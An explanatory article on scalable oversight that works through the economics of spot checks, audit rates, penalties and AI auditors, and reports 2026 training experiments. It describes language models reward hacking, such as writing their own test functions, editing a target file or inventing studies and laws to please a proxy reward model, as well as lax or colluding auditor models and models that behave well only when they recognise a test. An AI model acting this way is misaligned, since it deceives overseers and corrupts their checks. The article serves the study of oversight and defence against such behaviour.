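# Oversight when checking a claim costs far more than making it

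## Why can a claim cost more to check than to make?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work would take people too much time or effort to check in full. An AI can write a proof, program or research report in minutes, but an expert may need days to check it. This gap matters most during training, when developers reward a model for outputs that seem correct and the model learns to produce more like them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as supplying accurate supervision while models grow more powerful. The *maker* is the AI that produces a claim or other output, and the *checker* is the person, program or weaker AI that decides whether the output is right.

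Sudoku fits most people's intuition that checking is the easy part. Solving a puzzle may take an hour, but checking the finished grid only means looking over nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The claim "This program has no bug" is harder to check than to make. Anyone can say it in a second, but testing it by brute force, for a function that takes two 64-bit numbers, would mean trying all 2^128 inputs (about 3 × 10^38), because any one of them could refute it. A mathematical proof lies somewhere between the two, because it comes with its evidence but somebody has to read it.

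### Expense, delay and disagreement

A check can require too many resources or finish too late, or competent checkers can disagree about the result. All three happened in mathematics in the autumn of 2026.

The plainest reason is that some claims are cheap to produce but take a lot of work to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts that at very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars, and counts only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples, which a reader can often check by testing one object. Most of the others are general proofs, where a reader has to follow the argument. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts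 because of a single sign error, which broke the argument of one paper and a construction that two others depended on (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

Checking a proof takes much less time once it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step mechanically. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Cutts (2026) estimated in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading it at ordinary speed would take more than 3,500 eight-hour workdays. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and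 that an independently written one needed 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80.

People must still check that the statement proved by the code is the intended one, because the kernel confirms only that the code proves it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more, and a natural-looking two-line version in Lean asserts that no natural numbers satisfy it. That statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Checking the statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, since experts had already vetted a definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib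 communities certified both statement and proof one day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof spans tens of thousands of pages. Its statement in Lean rests on some 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

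Checking a claim can also take years. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew past 500 pages. Formal verification came only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, so anyone who had promised to pay once the proof was confirmed would have held the money for thirteen years. The expense of checking caused that delay, and better tools eventually ended it. With forecasts, spending more may not shorten the wait at all. If an AI predicts that a new alloy will survive twenty years in seawater, the decisive evidence won't be available for twenty years.

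More checking may not settle a disagreement. Cutts cites the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year before Alpöge's release that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, because the point of a proof is understanding. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that a theorem earns belief when people read, criticise and absorb it, and that mass-produced proofs will use up the attention needed to do so. Their concern about understanding is reasonable. A 265-page guide to the Riemann proof that Rubinstein (2026) posted in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* still left thirteen of its steps as unproved hypotheses, although every machine check had passed. This does not cast doubt on the theorem. But people can accept every fact about the machine check and still disagree about whether the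 output deserves credit, so an overseer who must assign a reward has to choose a standard. It is a worse problem when experts disagree about the facts themselves.

### What training does with a cheap check

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which rewards change a model. The developer has the model produce several outputs for a task, gives each a number (the reward), and adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less. After many rounds the model's habits are largely those that scored well. If π(y) is the probability that the model produces output y, and r(y) is the reward for it, training pushes up the expected reward

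J = Σ π(y) · r(y), summed over all possible outputs y.

Truth affects this formula only through r. For most tasks, the *full check*, the test the developer trusts, is too expensive to run on every output, so r comes from a *cheap check*, an affordable test that a wrong output may pass. Suppose the task is to repair a program and the cheap check is a set of ten tests. An honest repair passes 70% of the time, while code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers passes 95% of the time. Recognising the inputs earns more reward on average, so training strengthens that habit, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward from the cheap check without doing what the full check would approve. A cheap check makes reward hacking more likely partly because it runs on every output, which gives the model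 a lot of practice at finding what passes.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry even among Lean's users in 2026 that AI agents would exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing the proof. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and a spate of them turned up. Breitner, who wrote the faster of the two checkers in Sutherland's timings, has not yet seen an agent exploit one unasked. Lean's developers still responded with many independent checkers, including some, such as his, that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This is about as close as a low-effort check has come to a full check, and it took a community of specialists working in a domain with exact rules. Nothing comparable exists for a legal opinion or a market analysis.

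Four terms from economics and computer science describe what a better reward would have to achieve. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a stated probability whose expected value is highest when the maker states the probability it believes. Take a maker that believes a claim is 70% likely to be true. Under a naive rule that pays p if the claim is true and 1 − p if it is false, where p is the stated probability, stating 0.7 earns 0.58 on average and stating 1 earns 0.70, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Under the quadratic rule, which pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the claim is true and 1 − p² if it is false, a maker with belief q expects

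1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero exactly when p = q. Stating 0.7 now earns 0.79, and stating 1 earns 0.70. The rule needs a *settlement*, an event that determines the claim's reward, and a claim that nobody checks has no settlement.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the maker works honestly and the overseer never checks. If bluffing takes less effort and earns the same reward, the maker gains by switching to it. The arrangement is therefore not an equilibrium, even if the maker has behaved well so far, and training will tend to erode it. An equilibrium can also be dishonest. For example, two AI checkers that are each rewarded for agreeing with the other can settle into approving everything.

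The remaining two terms, *completeness* and *soundness*, describe a check rather than a payment. A check is complete if someone making a true claim can get it accepted, and sound if a false claim has only a small probability of passing. Soundness alone is not enough, because a check that rejects every claim is perfectly sound but never accepts a true one.

### A thousand records

Suppose an AI reads 1,024 company records and lists what it found in each, all for $1. An expert can check entries against their records without error for $1 per entry, so checking the whole list costs 1,024 times as much as making it. The AI then derives two claims from the list.

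Claim A is an exact total, such as the sum of all the payments in the records. One false entry can make the total wrong, much as one sign error invalidated three manuscripts.

Claim B is "most records comply with the law". Suppose that either a clear majority comply or at most 410 do. A majority is 513, so if Claim B is false, the AI must misreport at least 103 records, more than a tenth of the list, to make it look true. Guan and colleagues call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it depends on change, and Claim B has this property.

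The expert now makes a *spot check*, fully checking a random fraction of the entries after the AI has committed itself to the whole list. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, k random checks miss all of them with probability below (1 − ε)^k. If ε is a tenth, 44 checks bring this probability below 1%. A list with no false entries always passes, so the test is complete, and a false Claim B passes less than 1% of the time, so the test is also sound. The number of checks depends on ε, not the length of the list, so 44 would also be enough for a million records. For Claim A, the same 44 checks, at a cost of 44 dollars, would catch a single false entry about 4% of the time, and catching it 99% of the time would take 1,014 checks, nearly the whole list.

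### Oversight as a budget

Guan and colleagues give a realistic variant of this example, in which a language model reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. An expert could check the answer by reading the pages, but that would yield only one training label (a verdict that the developer can turn into a reward), and training needs a great many.

Discussions of oversight often start from an AI so far beyond people that nobody could ever understand what it did. There is a good case for starting somewhere more ordinary. A programmer who reviews an AI's change to a large code base could understand it, vulnerabilities included, given a week with the code and the full record of the AI's work. The lab has thousands of such changes to review and cannot spend a week on each. What it controls is the budget per output, and it can buy many cheap labels or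 a few expensive ones. With 10,240 dollars for expert checks on lists of the kind above, the choice looks like this:

| Entries checked per list | Lists covered | Chance of finding a single false entry (Claim A) | Chance of catching a false Claim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 44 | 232 | 4% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1% | 65% |
| 1 | 10,240 | 0.1% | 10% |

No row is best for every purpose. For Claim B, the lab can cover 232 lists with almost no loss of accuracy, but for Claim A, any saving removes nearly all of its power to detect a lone error. A better oversight method gets more accuracy for the same money, or the same accuracy for less. Time is also part of the budget, because slow labels leave agents idle while they wait for approval and are poorly suited to a training process that continually updates the model. The quantitative view has a limit, since an action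 can be so subtle that reviewing it would take more than the project's entire budget, which makes it in effect impossible to check.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing grows, but the cost of verifying the result stays high because checking takes human time and feedback is slow. As the gap widens, verification becomes the bottleneck on growth. They argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread because people can judge them in seconds. Longer tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, so each firm gains by deploying unchecked work that meets measurable targets but misses what people wanted. They warn that using AI to check AI may only add false confidence if both share the same blind spots.

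The theory explains well why firms would skip checks, but its assumption that verification stays expensive looks too strong for at least one field, mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's agents needed 11 days in September 2026 to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. How much work it takes to check a claim depends on the claim's form, which its maker can sometimes change.

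That leaves an overseer with three kinds of response. It can check rarely, running the full check on a few outputs that the maker cannot predict, with consequences large enough to make honesty the maker's best choice on every output. How rarely it can check depends on how much the maker gains by cheating and loses if caught. It can also wait to pay the maker until the facts come in, or pay sooner based on a stand-in such as a market price or the reports of other forecasters. Or it can make the check cheaper, for instance by training the maker to write answers that a weaker checker can follow, or by bringing in a second AI to look for mistakes. In Claim A, finding the one false entry among 1,024 by random sampling takes about a thousand dollars, but a second AI that has read the records and knows which entry is false could point to it, and the expert could then settle the matter for 1 dollar.

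## How often must claims be checked for honesty to pay?

Suppose an overseer runs the full check on a random fraction p of an AI's claims and accepts the rest. Count rewards from what honest work earns, so that honesty scores zero. A false claim earns the maker an extra g if nobody checks it and loses F if somebody does. On average it therefore earns

(1 − p) · g − p · F.

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

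p ≥ g / (g + F).

If a false claim gains 1 when it succeeds and loses 9 when it is caught, the overseer has to check one claim in ten. At that rate, ten false claims bring, on average, nine gains of 1 and one loss of 9, which cancel out. If the loss is 99, one check in a hundred is enough. The required rate doesn't depend on how much work a check takes, which makes the method attractive for claims that take days to check.

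For an AI in training, g and F are differences in reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, likewise say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The condition also assumes that the maker cannot tell which claims the overseer will check. A misaligned AI that recognises a test can behave well in it and do as it likes afterwards, as Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) point out in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*.

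When the checking rate is exactly g/(g + F), the maker is indifferent between honesty and dishonesty. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the pessimistic assumption that an indifferent maker does whatever is worst for the auditor. The auditor must then check at a rate slightly above this threshold, and in some cases there is no best rate, because the auditor could always lower it a little and still be above the threshold.

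### From crime to contracts

This reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Becker's offender keeps the gain even if convicted, so with a gain of 1 and a punishment of 9, the chance of conviction needed to deter the offence is one in nine instead of one in ten.

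Becker then asked how much enforcement a society should buy. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. If offenders respond only to the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment, a society can halve the probability, double the punishment, and deter just as much crime for less money. Repeating this leads to the cheapest policy, a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Becker thought real offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in punishment, as people who enjoy risk do, and estimates for seven felonies in American states usually showed that pattern. He also thought that judges and juries might become unwilling to convict as punishments grew.

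Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, added paid audits to models of contracts. Only the owner of a project knows what it earned, and an investor can find out only if somebody pays for an audit. Without an audit, the owner's payment cannot depend on the result, because the owner would always report whichever result required the smallest payment. Townsend's basic contract therefore has a fixed payment, with an audit only when the owner reports a result too poor to cover it, much like ordinary debt with bankruptcy.

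Townsend then showed that auditing every bad report is wasteful. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 40, and the owner owes the investor 50 after a good result and 20 after a bad one. After a good result, an honest owner keeps 50. An owner who falsely reports a bad result keeps 80 if the investor believes it, and nothing after an audit if the contract lets the investor take everything. Lying therefore gains the owner 30 without an audit and loses 50 with one, so auditing 30/80 of bad reports, or 37.5%, is enough to deter it (ignoring attitudes to risk). Auditing the other 62.5% would cost money without deterring more lies. For this reason, auditors in later models often choose their targets at random. Townsend added that if a liar's losses had no limit, the audit rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. It could not be zero, because then nothing would discourage lying.

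### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose the check condemns a false claim with probability d and a true claim with probability a, and that the maker ends up at −F either way. A false claim now earns g − p · d · (g + F) on average, and a true one earns −p · a · F. Honesty pays when

p ≥ g / (d(g + F) − aF),

provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. With g = 1 and F = 9, a check that catches 80% of falsehoods raises the necessary rate from 10% to 12.5%. If it also condemns 10% of true claims, the rate is about 14%. A check that condemns half of all claims, true or false, would need a rate of 200%, so no amount of checking with it makes honesty pay.

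The maker can be mistaken too. In Agarwal and colleagues' version of the model for noisy verdicts, an honest attempt sometimes produces a false claim, and a bluff is sometimes true. If each happens 10% of the time, the deterrent loses a fifth of its strength and the checking rate in the example rises to about 18%.

False alarms also penalise honest makers, who lose about 0.13 per claim at a check rate of 14% even if they make no errors. If a maker can decline to answer and score zero, it does better by declining than by answering honestly. The overseer then has to give true claims an extra reward, or training will favour declining to answer.

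Sampling from a list, as the expert did with the 1,024 company records, misses some false lists but never rejects a true one. Checking 20 entries catches a single false entry about 2% of the time, so for Claim A, the exact total, the penalty must be about 50 times the gain to deter the maker from including one. For Claim B, that most records comply with the law, 44 checks expose a falsified list about 99% of the time, so a penalty of just 1% of the gain is enough.

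Deterring a falsehood can cost much less than finding one. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough. Claim B is false only if at least 103 entries are false, so checking one random entry from every list gives the expert that chance for 1 dollar per list. The expert would learn very little about any particular list, but a maker that responds to the average reward would have no reason to falsify one. Claim A requires 103 checks per list for the same deterrent effect.

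### Paying for the few claims that get checked

A proper scoring rule needs a settlement, but most claims never get a full check. The standard remedy is to divide the score S by the probability of a check, pay S/p when the check happens, and pay nothing otherwise. The expected payment is

p · (S/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = S,

the same as if the overseer had checked everything, so the honest statement still earns the most on average.

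Dividing the score by the chance of a check matters most when that chance depends on what the maker says. Under the quadratic rule, a maker that is 70% sure of a claim expects a score of 0.79 if it says so and 0.70 if it pretends to be certain. If the overseer checks 10% of hedged claims and 50% of confident ones, and doesn't divide the score, the maker expects 0.079 for honesty and 0.35 for pretending. Dividing by the check rate restores the expected scores to 0.79 and 0.70, so honesty is again the better choice. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies a similar problem in markets where experts predict the effects of several possible actions. Only predictions about the chosen action can be scored, which can make some actions more valuable to an expert than others.

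What the overseer saves on checks it pays for in noise. The variance of the payment is E[S²]/p − (E[S])², where E means the average, and the first term grows without limit as p shrinks. For the honest maker at 70%:

| Share of claims checked | Payment after a check | Standard deviation per claim | Claims needed to reduce the noise to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 or 0.91 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.1 or 9.1 | 2.4 | 735 |
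| 1% | 51 or 91 | 8.1 | about 8,000 |

The target for the noise is 0.09 because the maker loses that much on average by pretending to be certain. Until the noise is about that small, it is hard to distinguish this habit from honesty in training. The overseer can avoid some of the noise by giving a constant reward c on every claim and adding (S − c)/p after a check, which leaves the average reward at S. With c = 0.79 and one claim in ten checked, reaching the target takes 42 claims instead of 735.

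### Limits on punishment

Very large penalties cause similar trouble, because the reward then depends on rare, extreme events, and in many settings such penalties are also unavailable. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how often claims must be checked when punishment is limited. In their example, students report their own scores on a home exam, between 0 and 1, and the teacher can call some of them in to find out their real scores. They require that honesty be every student's best strategy whatever the others do, that no honest student receive less than their true score, and that no grade fall below −ξ.

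To give every honest student exactly their true score, the teacher must audit a reported score of t with probability t/(t + ξ). This is the deterrence condition again, applied to a student who deserves zero and has t to gain and ξ to lose by lying. When the worst possible grade is zero, ξ is zero and the teacher has to audit everybody, because that student risks nothing by lying. The remaining way to save on audits is to give every student at least γ without question. A cheat then has those marks to lose, and the audit rate for reports above γ falls to (t − γ)/(t + ξ). With ξ = 0 and γ = 0.5, a reported score of 0.9 needs an audit 44% of the time. Meir and colleagues prove that when audits are accurate, no other scheme that meets their requirements can beat this family on both accuracy and the number of audits. An AI given tasks it cannot do honestly is in much the same position as the student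 who deserves zero.

Meir and colleagues have the auditor scrutinize reports more closely when they pay more, and so do Das and colleagues. Das and colleagues model people who claim benefits, and find that the audit rate for each kind of claim should rise with the payment and fall with the penalty. Under their assumptions, the auditor does no better by waiting to see how many claims of each kind come in before setting the rates.

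The threat of losing future deals can deter lying in place of a fine. In *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, Li and Libgober (2026) consider a chief executive who proposes companies to buy and wants any deal to go through, while the board wants only a good one. The board can pay to verify a proposal, and if it discovers a lie it never buys anything. Suppose a deal is worth 1 to the executive, and waiting honestly for a later one is worth V. If the board verifies with probability p, a lie about a bad company succeeds with probability 1 − p, so honesty pays when p is at least 1 − V. When verification is cheap and the horizon is long, the board's best plan includes a deadline at which it accepts any company. V rises as the deadline approaches, so the board can verify less and less often. If verification is expensive, the board should start it later, after a period in which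 it turns down some proposals at random. If the horizon is short and a bad company is worse than no deal, the rate of verification may instead rise towards the end.

### An auditor with its own incentives

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer sets a check rate and keeps to it. Das and colleagues show that for an overseer who can commit to a rate, a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never does harm. The result changes if the auditor decides when to check. Economists call this situation an inspection game, and an early example is a 1962 RAND study of sampling inspections under arms control agreements.

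Agarwal and colleagues apply the idea to two AI models in training, a solver (the maker) and an auditor that decides whether to send the solver's answer for a full check. Let h be the probability that the solver works honestly and p the probability of an audit. Dishonest work brings the solver a bonus g, and an audit that exposes it reduces the solver's reward by L. The auditor receives a bounty b for each exposure, pays c for every audit, and pays a further charge w if the work was honest. Each side then has a margin, the amount it gains by moving towards honesty or towards auditing:

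solver's margin = p · L − g

auditor's margin = b − c − h · (b + w).

A positive margin for the solver pushes it towards honesty, and a positive margin for the auditor pushes it towards auditing. If g lies between 0 and L and the bounty exceeds the cost of an audit, the two can never settle on fixed behaviour. When all work is honest, the auditor saves money by stopping. Once it stops, cheating pays. Widespread cheating makes audits profitable again, and the audits bring back honesty. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides act at random and both margins are zero:

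h = (b − c)/(b + w) and p = g/L.

The solver's rate of honest work depends only on the auditor's payoffs, and the audit rate depends only on the solver's. Take g = 1, L = 10, b = 10, c = 1 and w = 0 as the starting point:

| Change | Audit rate | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| Double the solver's loss, L = 20 | 5% | 90% |
| Double the auditor's bounty, b = 20 | 10% | 95% |
| Charge the auditor for auditing honest work, w = 2 | 10% | 75% |

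The second row shows the *paradox of penalties*, which the political scientist George Tsebelis described around 1990. A heavier penalty first makes the solver more honest. The auditor then finds less cheating, so some audits are no longer worth their cost and it carries out fewer. Cheating becomes attractive again and rises until one answer in ten is dishonest, as before, so the heavier penalty saves money on audits but doesn't make the work more honest.

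A larger bounty works in this table only because the full check is accurate. If the judge wrongly rules against 10% of honest work and the auditor collects a bounty of 20 each time, auditing honest work earns the auditor 2 on average and costs 1, so it will audit everything even if the solver never cheats.

Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with people in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the paradox predicts, but also deterred offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. A developer can avoid the problem by using a random number generator to choose the audits and paying for them regardless of the results. The paradox is a danger mainly where the auditor decides where to look, as when developers train one model to flag another's mistakes.

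### Keeping the auditor attentive

A developer would most like honest work without audits, but this can never be an equilibrium while dishonesty brings any gain. Even the mixed equilibrium is hard to reach, because two systems that learn from each other can circle around it indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. Models change their behavior gradually, so a developer who notices the auditor becoming lax can adjust the rewards before the solver learns to take advantage. Their controller holds one set of rewards fixed while both models train, measures their performance on fresh tasks, and uses the results to choose the next set from a menu. They do not prove that this process converges, but it did better than fixed rewards in a first trial on a coding model. It also depends on reliable verdicts for the fresh tasks, so it cannot replace the full check.

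Another approach gives the auditor something to find even when the solver is honest. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that makes a monitor answerable for monitoring, even when its observations are private and costly. In that scheme, somebody occasionally commits a violation on purpose to see whether the monitor reports it. Suppose the overseer plants known false claims in a fraction s of the outputs, pays b when the auditor exposes one and deducts m when it misses one. Auditing then beats skipping whenever

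s · (b + m) ≥ c,

even if every other claim is honest. With b = 10, c = 1 and no deduction, one output in ten has to be a plant. A deduction of 90 brings this down to one in a hundred. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or the auditor will learn to recognise the plants and ignore everything else.

Agarwal and colleagues get a similar effect without planting anything. In their proposal, the auditor reads every answer at low cost and flags suspected errors. An expensive judge then checks all flagged answers and a random fraction ρ of the rest. The developer draws this random sample only after the answer and the flag are fixed. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, both the auditor and the model that gave the answer can lose reward, so leaving errors unflagged does not protect the auditor.

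The random reviews can be rare if the auditor is good. Suppose the review rate ρ is 2%, the judge is accurate, and the auditor flags 60% of false answers and 5% of true ones. A false answer then reaches the judge about 61% of the time and a true one about 7%, so the solver does better by being honest if the loss from exposure is at least 1.6 times the gain from cheating. If the auditor stops flagging, a false answer reaches the judge only 2% of the time, and the loss has to be at least 50 times the gain.

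## What happens when spot checks are used to train language models?

The deterrence condition compares average rewards, but in practice the number of checks needed also depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes to the model. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used spot checks during training, on models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The full check was usually a program or a larger model that the researchers could have run on every answer. They deliberately limited its use, which let them measure how much cheating the spot checks missed.

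### Rewards relative to a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way of training language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes K answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each answer an *advantage*,

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push. Dividing by s is called normalisation, and some versions leave it out. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

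Suppose the cheap check pays a to the k answers that pass and b to the rest. The advantage of each passing answer is then

√( (K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k) ).

Both a and b have dropped out, so raising the reward for a pass doesn't change its advantage, which depends on how many other answers pass. With 16 answers, a lone pass has an advantage of 3.75, while each of eight passes has an advantage of 0.97. If all 16 pass, the advantage is zero. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when it is the only answer that passes.

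Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* to allocate a limited number of full checks. The overseer must decide which passing answers to check and what reward to give a caught hack. Giving it b, the same reward as any other failure, can remove the incentive to hack without training the model to avoid hacking. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four hacks and twelve failures, and a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5. Without a check, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If the overseer catches all four hacks and gives them 0.5, every answer has the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

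Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack the *reflected penalty*, 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. In this example the penalty is −2.5, which gives each hack an advantage of −1.68 and each failure an advantage of +0.56. This exactly reverses the update without a check.

### Checking the groups with the fewest passes first

Checking a whole group takes one full check per passing answer. In a group where the only passing answer is a hack, that one check reverses an advantage of 3.75. In a group with eight hacks, each check reverses an advantage of only 0.97. Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups in each batch, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have checked a fixed share of all passing answers. They prove that this order leaves the smallest total push towards hacks among rules that check whole groups, choose them only by their number of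 passes and use one fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check is never worth more in a group with more passes. This holds, for example, if the passing answers in any group are either all correct or all hacks, and hacks are no more common in groups with many passes than in groups with few.

The rule was tested in two settings. In the first, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved programming problems from LeetCode. The grader would run a function called run_tests if the answer supplied one, so the model could pass with faulty code by writing tests that the code satisfied. In the second, called Countdown-Code, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could pass by changing the target in its own solution file. The full check ran the real tests in the first setting and compared the answer with the original numbers and target in the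 second. Training started from models that already used these hacks in about a quarter of their answers, and lasted 40 steps.

These are the LeetCode results when a caught hack received the reflected penalty and the budget allowed checks on a third of passing answers:

| What the overseer checks | Hacks in the last ten steps | Full checks used |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 0 |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
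| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | about 2,580 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | under 0.2% | about 1,350 |

The ranges cover three runs with different random seeds. The low-pass-first rule used about half as many checks because the budget was a share of passing answers, and fewer answers passed once the hacks had gone. In Countdown-Code, with one run of each method, the final hacking rate was 0.08% with low-pass-first checks and 50% with random groups. The model trained with low-pass-first checks also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the test problems.

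Counting only answers that cheat successfully makes the random checks look better than they were. By the end of the LeetCode runs with random groups, between 84% and 95% of answers contained the model's own test function, including nearly all the correct ones. A correct answer that contains this function still passes the full check and earns the full reward, which helps the trick spread. With low-pass-first checks, fewer than 0.5% of answers contained the function.

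The penalty for a caught hack mattered as much as the choice of which groups to check. In single runs that checked eight groups per step and graded caught hacks as failures, the final hacking rate was 46% when the checks went to the groups with the fewest passes and 42% when they went to random groups. With the reflected penalty, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes brought the rate down to 0.04%. Checking every passing answer did not reliably end hacking when caught hacks were only graded as failures. Three such runs finished with hacking rates of 1%, 8% and 21%, while all three runs with the reflected penalty finished with none.

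Before a run, Li and colleagues could use the starting model's answers to about 1,000 prompts to add up the advantages that a design would leave on hacks. A negative total predicts that hacking will die out and a positive total predicts that it will persist. These predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs. The size of the total predicted training results poorly. One rule had a more negative total than low-pass-first checking but did worse in training.

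Low-pass-first checking also works only if there are enough checks and they start early enough. Checking 10% of passing answers left hacking at 40% to 45%, while checking 20% suppressed it. Once hacking is widespread, most hacks are in groups where nearly every answer passes, and the rule checks those groups last. A run that started from a later checkpoint and checked 20% of passing answers still ended with 31% of answers being hacks. These results assume that the full check is reliable. If it consistently missed some kinds of hack, training would push the model towards them.

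### Rarer checks with heavier penalties

Becker's way of saving on enforcement, with fewer checks and heavier penalties, can work in training only if the algorithm doesn't shrink the penalty's effect when it normalises rewards. However low a reward is, dividing by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, keeps its advantage at or above −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for a group of K = 16. When Li and colleagues raised the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 with a 10% budget, hacking fell to 2% by about step 20, then rose to 10% by step 40 and to 45% within ten steps of further training. In another run with the same budget, they kept the ordinary penalty but multiplied the change in the checked groups' advantages by 3.1 after normalisation, and hacking ended at 0.04%.

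The same limit defeats inverse-probability payment, which divides a correction by the chance of a check. In Countdown-Code a pass earned 1.2, the reflected penalty was −0.8 and the overseer checked each passing answer with probability 0.28. A caught hack therefore received

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94.

If a group of eight answers contains four hacks and four failures, and the overseer catches one hack, the caught hack has an advantage of −2.42 after normalisation, but the three uncaught hacks still have +0.59 each. Averaged over all the possible results of the random checks, a hack in this group has an advantage of about +0.03. It would be −0.94 if the overseer checked every answer and +0.94 if it checked none. The correction therefore cancels the pressure towards hacking but creates hardly any pressure against it, and in training the hacking rate levelled off at 19%.

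Without normalisation, the inverse-probability correction is right on average, and hacking fell below 1% in all three runs. But the models solved between 6.1 and 11.8 points fewer test problems than models trained with low-pass-first checks. Another version, which rescales a whole group's advantages after normalisation and is also right on average, lowered accuracy by between 8.0 and 11.5 points. Models trained with a full check on every passing answer came within about two points of the low-pass-first models, so the update that both corrections estimate does not explain the loss. Low-pass-first checking used 28% as many checks as full checking. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections and to which groups were checked. In one run, the rescaled version recovered most of the lost accuracy when it checked groups with few passes more often. They could not tell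 which part of the randomness lowers accuracy.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off between frequency and severity directly in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using a training method similar to GRPO but without normalisation. Their quick check was a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two answers is better and score them accordingly. Its score was the proxy reward. Their full check, the gold reward, was the average score of two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters each. They put both rewards on the same scale and call the proxy reward minus the gold reward *rent*, the economist's word for income received without producing anything useful. After training against one such proxy, models invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, because the proxy scored confident specifics highly and could not check facts.

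In the audit experiments, the model in training had 1.7 billion parameters. With probability p, the overseer replaced an answer's proxy reward with its gold reward and subtracted F times any rent above a tolerance. Wang and colleagues kept p · F at 1, so the expected fine for a given answer was the same at every audit rate. An answer that exceeds the tolerance by 0.5, for example, always loses 0.5 on average. The spread around that average is very different:

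| Answers checked | F | Fine for an excess of 0.5 | Standard deviation of the fine | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 25 | 3.5 | 67.2% |
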